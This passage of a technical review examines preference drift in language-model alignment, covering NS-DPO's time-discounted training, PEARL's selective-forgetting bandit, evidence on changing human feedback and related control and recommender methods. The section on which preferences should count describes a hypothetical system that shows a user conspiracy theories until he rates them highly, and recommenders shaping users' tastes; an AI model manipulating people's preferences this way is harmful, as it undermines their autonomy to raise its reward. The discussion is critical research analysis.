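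At ρ = 0.95, the final third of the data, where preferences are stable, gets about 82% of the weight, compared with a third under ordinary DPO. The gain in accuracy is modest by comparison. The labels are drawn at random from divided opinion, which limits any method's accuracy, and the model also has to infer a country's views on new questions from its views on other questions.

### A sudden switch between reward models

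To test abrupt changes, Son and colleagues used prompts and answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They labelled the comparisons with one reward model, PairRM, then switched to another, ArmoRM, at step 51, 66 or 81 of 100. They also varied the share of comparisons on which the two models' labels differ, from 50% to 100%. They trained on 10,000 comparisons, about 100 per step, and tested on 500 labelled by ArmoRM.

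The table shows how much of the total weight falls on comparisons from after the switch.

| Switch at step | Ordinary DPO | NS-DPO, ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |

If a switch at step 81 reverses every label, ordinary DPO trains on four outdated labels for each current one, so it learns the old preferences. NS-DPO gives the current labels most of the weight in all three cases. This fits the results, in which NS-DPO stayed above 50% accuracy throughout and its advantage grew as the switch came later. The largest gaps were about 20 percentage points.

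When the reward models disagree less often, many old labels are still correct. If half the labels change at step 81, 60% of all labels agree with the new reward model, so equal weighting does little harm. Son and colleagues report that the two methods performed alike when at most 70% of the labels changed. By the same calculation, we would expect this for the two earlier switches. But if 70% of the labels change at step 81, only 44% of all labels are correct, so we would expect forgetting to help somewhat.

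All three switches came early enough that, with ρ = 0.95, the new labels got most of the weight. With a switch at step 88 or later, the old labels would still get most of it, and NS-DPO would also tend to learn the old preferences. A smaller ρ would suit late switches better. At ρ = 0.9, comparisons from after step 81 get 88% of the weight instead of 65%, but the effective sample size falls from about 3,850 comparisons to 1,900, which may still be enough.

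A third dataset, with 15,000 training and 2,000 test comparisons, contains prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The labels are based first on helpfulness and later on safety, which often conflict on such prompts. NS-DPO again did better than DPO after sudden switches, including when 70% of labels changed, and by more than 10 points when the change was gradual. The printed formula for the gradual change probably contains a misprint that swaps the two reward functions in the middle stage. As printed, the labels would jump to safety at step 33, drift back towards helpfulness and jump to safety again at step 66, whereas Son and colleagues describe the change as gradual.

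### What these tests leave open

In the sudden-switch tests on the third dataset, Son and colleagues set

ρ = 1 − ln(100)/(100 − s),

where s is the step at which the labels switch. This gives the old data at most about 1% of the weight. For a switch at step 81, ρ would be 0.76 and the memory about four steps. The result is almost a restart at a known moment, which a developer who doesn't know when preferences changed can't reproduce. The experiments with a fixed ρ of 0.95 are better evidence for the method.

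They also trained NS-DPO on UltraFeedback without any switch, and it matched ordinary DPO. They conclude that developers can use it without harm even if they don't know whether preferences have drifted. The test is too small to establish that, because with 500 test comparisons, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so a small loss could go unnoticed. The reduced effective sample size would also matter more in a smaller dataset.

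Old preferences can also enter through the reference model. Before applying DPO or NS-DPO, Son and colleagues trained the reference model to imitate the preferred answers in the dataset. They did not discount older data at this stage, so answers that people had preferred only before the shift counted in full. The penalty then keeps the final model close to this reference. As *Controllable AI* (2026) points out, such a penalty limits how far a model can move but does not repair an outdated reward. Discounting older data when training the reference model too would be an obvious improvement.

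All the language-model tests used Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model from 2023, and trained only a small set of added weights. None compared the answers the trained models write. Most importantly, all the drift was simulated, as in *PEARL*. Simulating drift with two reward models that disagree on every comparison makes for a much harsher test than most changes in human opinion would.

Some work from 2026 looks at keeping earlier preferences while learning new ones. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) updates a model, Qwen3-8B, continually as it talks to a simulated user. After 50 interactions, its answers suited the user's preferences better than the original model's in more than 85% of comparisons. When three compatible preferences arrived one after another, 500 interactions apart, the model learned each new one and kept the earlier ones. NS-DPO would reduce the weight of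 the first preference because it was older. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, describes a loss with one term for satisfying current preferences and another for keeping earlier, validated behaviour. Safety training is a plausible use for the second term, since a model should keep refusing to help with weapons even if nobody has recently labelled a comparison about them.

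### How much real feedback drifts

There is good evidence that people's answers change, but less evidence that their preferences do. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed answers from 404 participants who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six scenarios appeared twice in every session. On average, participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated scenario 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the scenario, and did so more often when the choice was difficult.

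Much of this could be noise, because some of the repetitions came within a single session. But two results suggest real change. Models fitted to one person's answers in different sessions agreed slightly less as the time between sessions grew. In three of four tests, prediction errors for the least consistent group rose with the number of questions since training. Keswani and colleagues cite NS-DPO and argue that giving recent answers more weight is appropriate when people have changed their minds, but not when their answers are merely inconsistent.

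Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants described new experiences they had planned for the next two weeks, listed six preferences that each event might affect, and rated those preferences before and after. For 17.5% of the 470 events that took place or were under way, two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. With a threshold of two points, the figure was 46%. These counts don't subtract the ordinary inconsistency of ratings, so the events may not have caused all the changes. About 87% of the participants worked in data annotation or AI training, so they are not typical of the public. They resemble the people who label preference data, but here they rated their own everyday tastes rather than a chatbot's answers.

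The same work shows that relying on recency can fail for individual users, because their latest messages may not reveal a new preference. In its simulated conversations, a user may mention becoming a chief executive without saying that she now wants more direct advice, so her most recent explicit statement of the preference is out of date. Older messages may also contain the only statement of preferences that still hold. Giving language models only the most recent parts of a conversation history lowered the accuracy of all 25 models tested.

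Changes in how developers collect feedback can also look like drift. LMArena (2025) examined votes on Chatbot Arena from April to July 2025, when the site introduced a new interface. Visitors could now continue a conversation after voting, with two new models, which received the winning answer as context. Including these later votes lowered the scores of all of Google's Gemini models. Users also submitted harder prompts and more programming questions, while the effect of an answer's style on votes stayed fairly stable. A learner that forgets old data would follow the changed scores even if they came from the new interface rather than a change in users' preferences.

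*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* argues that labels may also vary with time on the task, breaks, workload and what labelers have just read. If labelers tire towards the end of a project, NS-DPO gives their least careful labels the most weight. Recording these conditions would help separate fatigue from changed preferences. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking users for a second judgment after a related event in their lives. Someone who liked a chatbot's travel advice could rate it again after the trip. If the rating changed, the trip would give some indication of why.

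### Which preferences should count

Even with perfect data on how a user's preferences changed, a developer still has to decide which of them the model should follow. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore this and order fast food. A learner that gives the latest request the most weight will order it. Whether that respects her wishes depends on which of them should have authority, and a developer can't determine that from the dates alone.

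The problem becomes more serious when the system itself changes the user's preferences. In another of their examples, a system can show a user, Bob, conspiracy theories. He rates this at −100 at first, but it makes him a believer, and he then rates it at +100. If the system maximises the sum of his ratings over more than two steps, with each rating based on his preferences at that step, it will convert him. Under his original preferences it should never show him the material, even though he would always want it to once converted. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for such cases.

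| Objective | Preferences that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those held at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | Those held at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial | Those held at the start | Can lock people into old preferences |
| Natural shifts | Those people would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people to improve them |
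| Constrained real-time | Those held at each moment, with influence ruled out | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | Those held now, looking one step ahead | Still allows clickbait, and limits capability |
| Privileged | One chosen set | Someone has to choose it |
| Unambiguous benefit | All possible sets, each of which must prefer the system to inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Son and colleagues reply that their setting differs because they train on a fixed dataset and then release a model that no longer changes. They place NS-DPO closest to two of these objectives, "privileged" and "initial". It is "privileged" because they decide that present preferences matter most, and "initial" because future users will interact with a model that matches their past preferences.

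The reply is right about a single round of training. A model that learns from a fixed dataset can't earn a higher reward by changing the people who labelled it. But developers train new models regularly, and the people who label the next dataset may have used the previous model for months. Forgetting gives the most weight to the newest labels, which that model has had the most time to influence. Carroll and colleagues warn that periodic retraining may not undo an unwanted influence, because people who have already changed may ask for more of the same. The reply also describes which preferences NS-DPO chooses without giving a reason for the choice.

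*Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (Brown and Agarwal, 2024) studies how far a recommender can influence a user's preferences. In its model, the recommender repeatedly shows the user a menu of several items, and the user picks one at random, with probabilities that depend on past choices. Older choices fade geometrically from the user's memory. If each new choice multiplies the influence of earlier ones by 0.98, then 100 choices after the recommender changes its menus, 87% of the user's memory comes from the new menus. A learner that also forgets old choices would mistake the resulting taste for one the user had always had.

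They prove that this kind of influence can be powerful. If people's liking for an item grows roughly in proportion to how often they have recently chosen it, a recommender can learn to earn almost as much per round as it would from nearly any fixed mix of choices, even without advance information about how the user's preferences respond. This result is about a mathematical model, but a recent experiment found a similar effect in people. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a person the next time. They made that choice immediately afterwards, so the effect may have been short-lived.

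Son and colleagues mention that NS-DPO could target any date, not only the present, by discounting comparisons according to how long before or after that date they were made. A developer who suspected that a chatbot had changed its users' preferences could give the most weight to comparisons from the months before its release. This would avoid rewarding the chatbot's influence, but it would also discount preferences that people had since changed for good reasons.

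## PEARL: forgetting only what has gone stale

NS-DPO weights each comparison only by its date, but a person's preferences rarely all change together. Suppose someone who liked short answers from a chatbot starts to prefer long ones but cares about accuracy as much as before. Her old ratings are now misleading about length but still informative about accuracy. A learner that forgets uniformly discounts them for both. If it has received 10,000 ratings and ρ is 0.99, the standard error of its estimate of how much she values accuracy is about seven times larger than necessary. For the same reason, a long memory improved the estimates for pairs that kept their order in the Borda experiment.

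Rashmi Gangadharaiah and Balakrishnan Narayanaswamy of Amazon Web Services call this situation *partial stationarity*. In *PEARL*, they propose an algorithm of the same name, designed to lower confidence only where its predictions have gone wrong.

### How PEARL chooses an answer

PEARL picks one of several candidate answers to a user's question and receives the user's rating of only that answer. A small neural network turns a description of the user and the answer into a list g of 128 features, and predicts the rating, μ, from them. PEARL also tracks how much evidence it has and how accurate its predictions have been.

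The evidence is in a matrix A, which is D-LinUCB's matrix V without the discounting: it starts as λI, and each rating adds ggᵀ. The uncertainty about an answer with features g is

σ = √(gᵀA⁻¹g).

If A contains the equivalent of 100 observations along some direction, an answer of length 1 in that direction has σ = 0.1.

For each user, PEARL keeps a running average, ε, of the size of its prediction errors. If the user gives the rating r, then

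new ε = 0.3·ε + 0.7·|r − μ|.

This is a forgetting average with a memory length of only 1.4 ratings. PEARL picks the answer with the highest μ + 4·ε·σ, so it experiments more with users whose ratings it has recently predicted badly.

After the ordinary update of A, PEARL checks whether the error was larger than the user's running average. If it was, and the average is above 0.05, PEARL restores some uncertainty along g:

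new A⁻¹ = A⁻¹ + η·(r − μ)²·ggᵀ,

where η is 0.01. A cap keeps the uncertainty in every direction at or below its starting level. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy call this step *injection*.

Injection affects which answers PEARL tries, but not the ratings it predicts. The predictions change only when PEARL retrains the network, which it does every 1,000 interactions on at most the 2,000 most recent ratings. The training data therefore come from an ordinary sliding window, and PEARL forgets selectively only in its uncertainty estimates. PEARL also rebuilds A after each retraining, so an injection lasts for at most 1,000 interactions.

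### One update by hand

Suppose ε is 0.1 and there are only two features, length (−1 for short, +1 for long) and accuracy. PEARL has the equivalent of 100 observations along each, so A⁻¹ has 0.01 in both diagonal positions. PEARL picks a short answer of average accuracy, with g = (−1, 0), and predicts a rating of 0.8. The user now wants long answers and rates the answer 0.2.

1. The ordinary update lowers the length entry of A⁻¹ from 1/100 to 1/101, or 0.0099.
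2. The error of 0.6 exceeds 0.1, so PEARL adds 0.01 × 0.36 = 0.0036. The length entry becomes 0.0135, as if PEARL had discarded 27 of its 101 observations about length. The accuracy entry stays at 0.01.
3. The running average rises to 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.45.

The exploration bonus for an answer that differs from the average only in length rises from 0.04 to 0.21. It would have risen to 0.18 even without the injection, because most of the increase comes from ε, which raises the bonus in every direction, including accuracy.

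The example works because the answer had only one feature. If the disappointing answer was both short and accurate, with g = (−1, 1), the same injection raises the entries for length and accuracy equally, to 0.0135 each, because a single bad rating isn't enough to tell which feature was responsible. For another short, accurate answer, σ rises from 0.141 to 0.184, while for a long, accurate answer it stays at 0.141. The larger bonus therefore goes to answers like the one the user just rejected, not to what she now wants. The features a network learns may not match this example, but the added uncertainty is always greatest for answers that resemble the one that failed.

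### Directional forgetting in control engineering

Engineers encountered the problem of uniform forgetting long before neural bandits existed. An adaptive controller, such as a ship's autopilot, estimates how the machine responds to its controls, often by least squares with a forgetting factor. While the ship holds a straight course, new data contain no information about how it turns, but the old data about turning keep losing weight. After 1,000 such steps at ρ = 0.99, the corresponding entry of A⁻¹ is about 23,000 times larger, and a little noise can then throw the estimate far off. This growth is commonly called *covariance blow-up* or *covariance windup* (Lai and Bernstein, 2024, *SIFt-RLS*). The value of ρ also needs careful choice. *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting* (Goel, Bruce and Bernstein, 2020) reports that engineers typically find suitable values between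 0.99 and 0.9999 by trial and error.

In 1981, Fortescue, Kershenbaum and Ydstie made the forgetting factor depend on the squared prediction error, so that a controller forgets faster when its predictions are poor. The factor still applies to every direction at once. Sælid, Egeland and Foss (1985), in *A solution to the blow-up problem in adaptive controllers*, found in simulations that a variable factor alone does not rule out blow-up.

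*Directional forgetting*, which Kulhavý and Kárný introduced in 1984, discards old information only in the directions that the newest observation measures. *Generalized Forgetting Recursive Least Squares* (2023) gives one such rule, which adds

((1−ρ)/ρ) · ggᵀ / (gᵀAg)

to A⁻¹ before the ordinary update. This has the same form as PEARL's injection, but its size does not depend on the error. In the first hand example with ρ = 0.99, it adds 0.0001, which removes one of the 100 observations about length just before the new one arrives. PEARL's injection was 36 times as large.

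A controller also uses A⁻¹ to decide how far to move its estimate after an error, so forgetting makes it learn faster, whereas in PEARL forgetting only makes the learner explore more. Directional forgetting protects knowledge for which there is no new data, whether or not that knowledge is still correct. The ratings of a chatbot's answers keep providing data about both length and accuracy, so directional forgetting would forget both. Lai and Bernstein prove that their version keeps A⁻¹ within fixed limits even if some directions never receive data, but it does not try to identify which parameters have changed.

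Woo, Svoronos and Crisalle (1995) come closer to that in *A directional forgetting factor for single-parameter variations*. They point out that the error-driven factor from 1981 can slow convergence when only one parameter changes, because it affects all of them equally. They instead give each parameter its own factor, which they set by comparing how well estimates of one parameter at a time account for the data in a recent window. In their simulations, this sped up convergence after a single change and did no worse after several. For the chatbot, a window of ratings could separate length from accuracy, which a single rating cannot do.

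### Results on PRISM

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested PEARL on PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,500 people rated answers from 21 language models. They rescaled the ratings to a range of 0 to 1 and kept the 5,011 interactions with four answers whose ratings differed by more than 0.3. They trained the learner on half of each user's data, then inverted all the ratings of some users, so that each of these users' favourite answer became their least favourite. The learner then went through the remaining interactions ten times. The table gives the average reward on the tenth pass, over 20 runs. The greedy learner retrains the same way PEARL does but always picks the answer with the highest predicted rating.

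| Users flipped | PEARL | PEARL without injection | Greedy | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.681 | not given | 0.684 | 0.554 |
| 25% | 0.651 | 0.649 | 0.631 | 0.548 |
| 50% | 0.641 | 0.616 | 0.601 | 0.542 |
| 75% | 0.667 | 0.640 | 0.621 | 0.537 |

When preferences flipped for half the users, PEARL scored 4.0 points higher than greedy selection, where a point is 0.01. When nobody's preferences changed, the two scored the same within the margin of error. Retraining mattered more than any method of exploration. In the test with half the users flipped, a model that never retrained scored 0.541, six points below greedy selection.

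PEARL's headline lead of 2.5 points over the best neural bandit is measured against PEARL without injection. But another baseline, which resets its entire uncertainty matrix when the average error across users gets too high, scored 0.621. That reduces the lead to 2.0 points and shows that a well-timed uniform reset can do better than no forgetting. The greedy learner's score also varies between tables. It is 0.613 in a test of the data filter with the same settings, which puts PEARL's lead over it at 2.8 points.

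PEARL led the sliding-window and discounted learners by about 3 to 10 points. Both kinds of learner did better with milder forgetting. The discounted learner's reward rose from 0.581 at ρ = 0.99 to 0.614 at ρ = 0.999, and the sliding-window learner's rose from 0.544 to 0.560 as the window grew from 200 interactions to 1,000. These memories are very short for a system with so many users. A typical user returns after roughly 1,500 interactions, by which time ρ = 0.999 has reduced the weight of her last rating to 22%, and ρ = 0.99 has reduced it almost to zero. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy conclude that there is no middle ground between too mild and too aggressive, but they tested only two discount factors. Discounting a user's old ratings only when that user gave a new one would have made a fairer comparison.

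### What the flips leave untested

For each user who changes, the test inverts all of their ratings, so someone who valued accuracy now prefers inaccurate answers. The shift is partial only in that some users don't change, so the test does not include a user like the one in the opening example.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy argue that staleness is nonetheless concentrated in certain features. After a flip, prediction errors were somewhat larger for users who had said in a survey that they cared strongly about helpfulness (a correlation of 0.18), fluency (0.15) or factuality (0.13), but not for those who cared about creativity. This pattern more likely reflects which preferences the model had learned well by the time of the flip. It can't show which preferences changed, because every rating had flipped.

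Going through the data ten times also favours exploration. The learner sees the same question with the same four answers on every pass, so if it tries a different answer on the first pass, it can use what it learned on the other nine. Chatbot users seldom ask the same question ten times, so the first pass is closest to real use. On that pass, the greedy learner led by 1.3 points when a quarter of users were flipped. When half were flipped, PEARL led by 0.4 points, which was not statistically significant, and both learners were barely better than random choice. PEARL was clearly ahead only when three quarters were flipped, by 4.7 points.

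The benefit of injection appeared late and only after large, abrupt changes. When half the users flipped, the benefit was 0.3 points on the fifth pass and 2.5 on the tenth. When a quarter flipped, it was still only 0.2 points on the tenth. In another test, the preferences of three quarters of the users changed gradually over three passes and then settled. The benefit of injection there was also 0.2 points, although PEARL still beat the greedy learner by 3.6.

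### What unchanged users lost

One comparison in the paper suggests that selective forgetting served users who had not changed less well than before, although it should serve them equally well. With half the users flipped, the average regret was as follows.

| Users | PEARL | Greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped | 0.227 | 0.355 |
| Not flipped | 0.240 | 0.190 |

PEARL did 12.8 points better for users whose preferences had flipped and 5.0 points worse for the rest. Averaging the two groups gives a lead of 3.9 points, which matches the overall result. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy also say that PEARL led by about 5 points among the flipped users and that the methods performed similarly for the rest. That would give an overall lead of only 2.5 points, so the regret figures fit the overall result better.

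A likely cause is that all users share one network and one matrix A. The features depend partly on the user, which should keep users' uncertainties separate, but users with similar features still affect each other. Removing the user features lowered PEARL's reward by 2.9 points, slightly more than removing injection did.

When a recommender relies on similar users, one person's change can spoil the recommendations for others. Huleihel, Pal and Shayevitz (2021), in *Learning User Preferences in Non-Stationary Environments*, treat this spillover as the main difficulty. Their algorithm divides time into batches. At the start of each batch, it recommends the same random items to everyone and groups the users who mostly agree. It repeats this test at random moments, and if someone now belongs to a different group, it stops using what it learned about that person until the next batch. It carries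 on as before with everyone else. The algorithm must be given a limit on the number of changes in advance, and every test uses up recommendations on random items. In experiments on real data, it beat methods designed for fixed preferences even when preferences did not change.

### Noise also triggers the update

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy expect injection to become rare once the model predicts well. But the trigger compares each error with the user's average error rather than with a fixed standard. If preferences are stable and ratings are noisy, the latest error will exceed the average of earlier ones nearly half the time (42% to 50% for normally distributed errors, depending on how many earlier errors are averaged). PEARL's injection fires in about 40% of interactions, close to what noise alone would produce. The threshold of 0.05 prevents these injections only for users whose ratings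 PEARL predicts to within 5% of the scale.

These false alarms limit how confident PEARL can become. Suppose 40% of ratings trigger an injection, each with an error of 0.3. Along a direction that every rating measures, the injections cancel the ordinary updates once A⁻¹ has fallen to about 0.019, the level after about 53 observations. Until the next rebuild, more ratings do not reduce the uncertainty further, even if preferences never change.

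The trigger also has little effect. A version that injects after every rating scored 0.637, compared with 0.641 for the standard version. Reducing η to a tenth of its default raised the score to 0.645.

### What the theory covers

PEARL's proofs support less than its summary suggests. The single interaction that the paper gives as PEARL's detection time for a shift is the half-life of the running average ε, rounded up to a whole rating. It doesn't measure how long the ranking takes to become right again. The predictions stay the same until the next retraining, and the regret analysis assumes the length of the recovery.

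Another result is that regret grows linearly after a shift for any non-adaptive policy, meaning one that never learns from ratings given after the shift. If half the users flip and the old favourite is 0.3 worse than the new one, such a policy loses at least 0.15 per interaction forever. The result doesn't apply to the greedy learner or the discounted learners, because they all keep updating.

PEARL's regret bound includes a term for unchanged users, equal to twice the average prediction error for every interaction, although the bound is supposed to grow with the number of users who change and not with the total. The term disappears only if PEARL predicts unchanged users' ratings almost perfectly, which noisy ratings make impossible. For the PRISM experiment, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy calculate a bound of about 161,000 for 750 changed users with 33 interactions each. Each interaction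 can add at most 1 to the regret, so the regret for these users could never exceed 24,750.

Proposition 5 addresses the central claim that selective forgetting is more efficient than uniform forgetting. Suppose preferences shift in s of d feature directions, and the goal is to raise the learner's uncertainty in those s. If the learner is equally uncertain in every direction, uniform forgetting adds d/s times the useful amount of uncertainty. Selective forgetting adds uncertainty only along the shifted directions, so all of it is useful. With 128 features and a shift in five directions, uniform forgetting adds about 26 times as much uncertainty as selective forgetting.

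The proof assumes that the injections go exactly where preferences have shifted, but PEARL injects along the features of any answer that disappoints. In the example of the short, accurate answer, half the added uncertainty went to accuracy, so the ratio was 2, as with uniform forgetting when d = 2 and s = 1. In general, if an answer's features are spread evenly over all directions, injection has no advantage by this measure. The ratio measures uncertainty rather than reward, so PEARL's lead of 3 to 10 points over uniform methods does not confirm it.

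### Old ratings on Netflix

Early evidence that old data can remain useful after preferences change came from the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. In *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, Koren (2009) used more than 100 million dated ratings, collected over six years from about half a million customers, and tested predictions on ratings each customer gave after those used for training. He tried many rates of exponential decay on two standard kinds of recommender. Predictions improved as the decay became milder and were best with no decay.

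Netflix customers' tastes and rating habits did shift over the years, and in early 2004 the average rating jumped from about 3.4 stars to above 3.6. Koren explains that many old preferences persisted, and that even outdated ratings helped show which films appeal to the same people. With about 200 ratings per customer, losing this information outweighed the benefit of removing stale data. Mild forgetting also worked better for the discounted learners on PRISM, where each user supplied far fewer ratings.

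Koren instead modeled what changes separately from what doesn't. The 2010 version of *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* starts from a baseline that uses only the average rating level of each film and each customer. Letting these levels and the customers' rating scales vary over time reduced the baseline's typical error from 0.980 stars to 0.956. Netflix's own system, which also took individual tastes into account, had an error of 0.951. The largest improvement came from modeling sudden changes in a customer's level that lasted a single day. A long-term forgetting average would have mixed such days into its estimate of the customer's lasting preferences.

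Another of his models predicts a customer's rating of one film from her ratings of similar films. It does give ratings less weight as they age, at a rate it learns for each customer, but only when it predicts her current taste. It weights all ratings equally when it learns which films are similar, because if thousands of people gave two films high ratings in the same week of 2001, that is still evidence that the films are alike, even if those people have since lost interest in both. This treatment of old ratings, together with the time-varying levels, reduced the model's error from 0.900 to 0.889. That was a substantial gain in a contest where many teams took three years to lower the error from 0.951 to 0.855.
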